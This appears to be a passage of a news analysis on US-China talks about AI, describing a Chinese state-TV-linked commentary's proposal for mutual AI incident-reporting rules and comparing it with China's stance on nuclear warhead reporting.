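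Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wants the channel to be stricter. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it proposed that the two sides agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one fails to report. It argued that nobody can build a record of cases without reports, or work out how the risks develop without that record.

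Chinese officials have never accepted a reporting duty for nuclear warheads. One explanation is that American reports would make up most of the record, at least at first. An AI reporting duty would require Chinese companies to admit their accidents too, so it would test whether Beijing values the warnings enough to send its own. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
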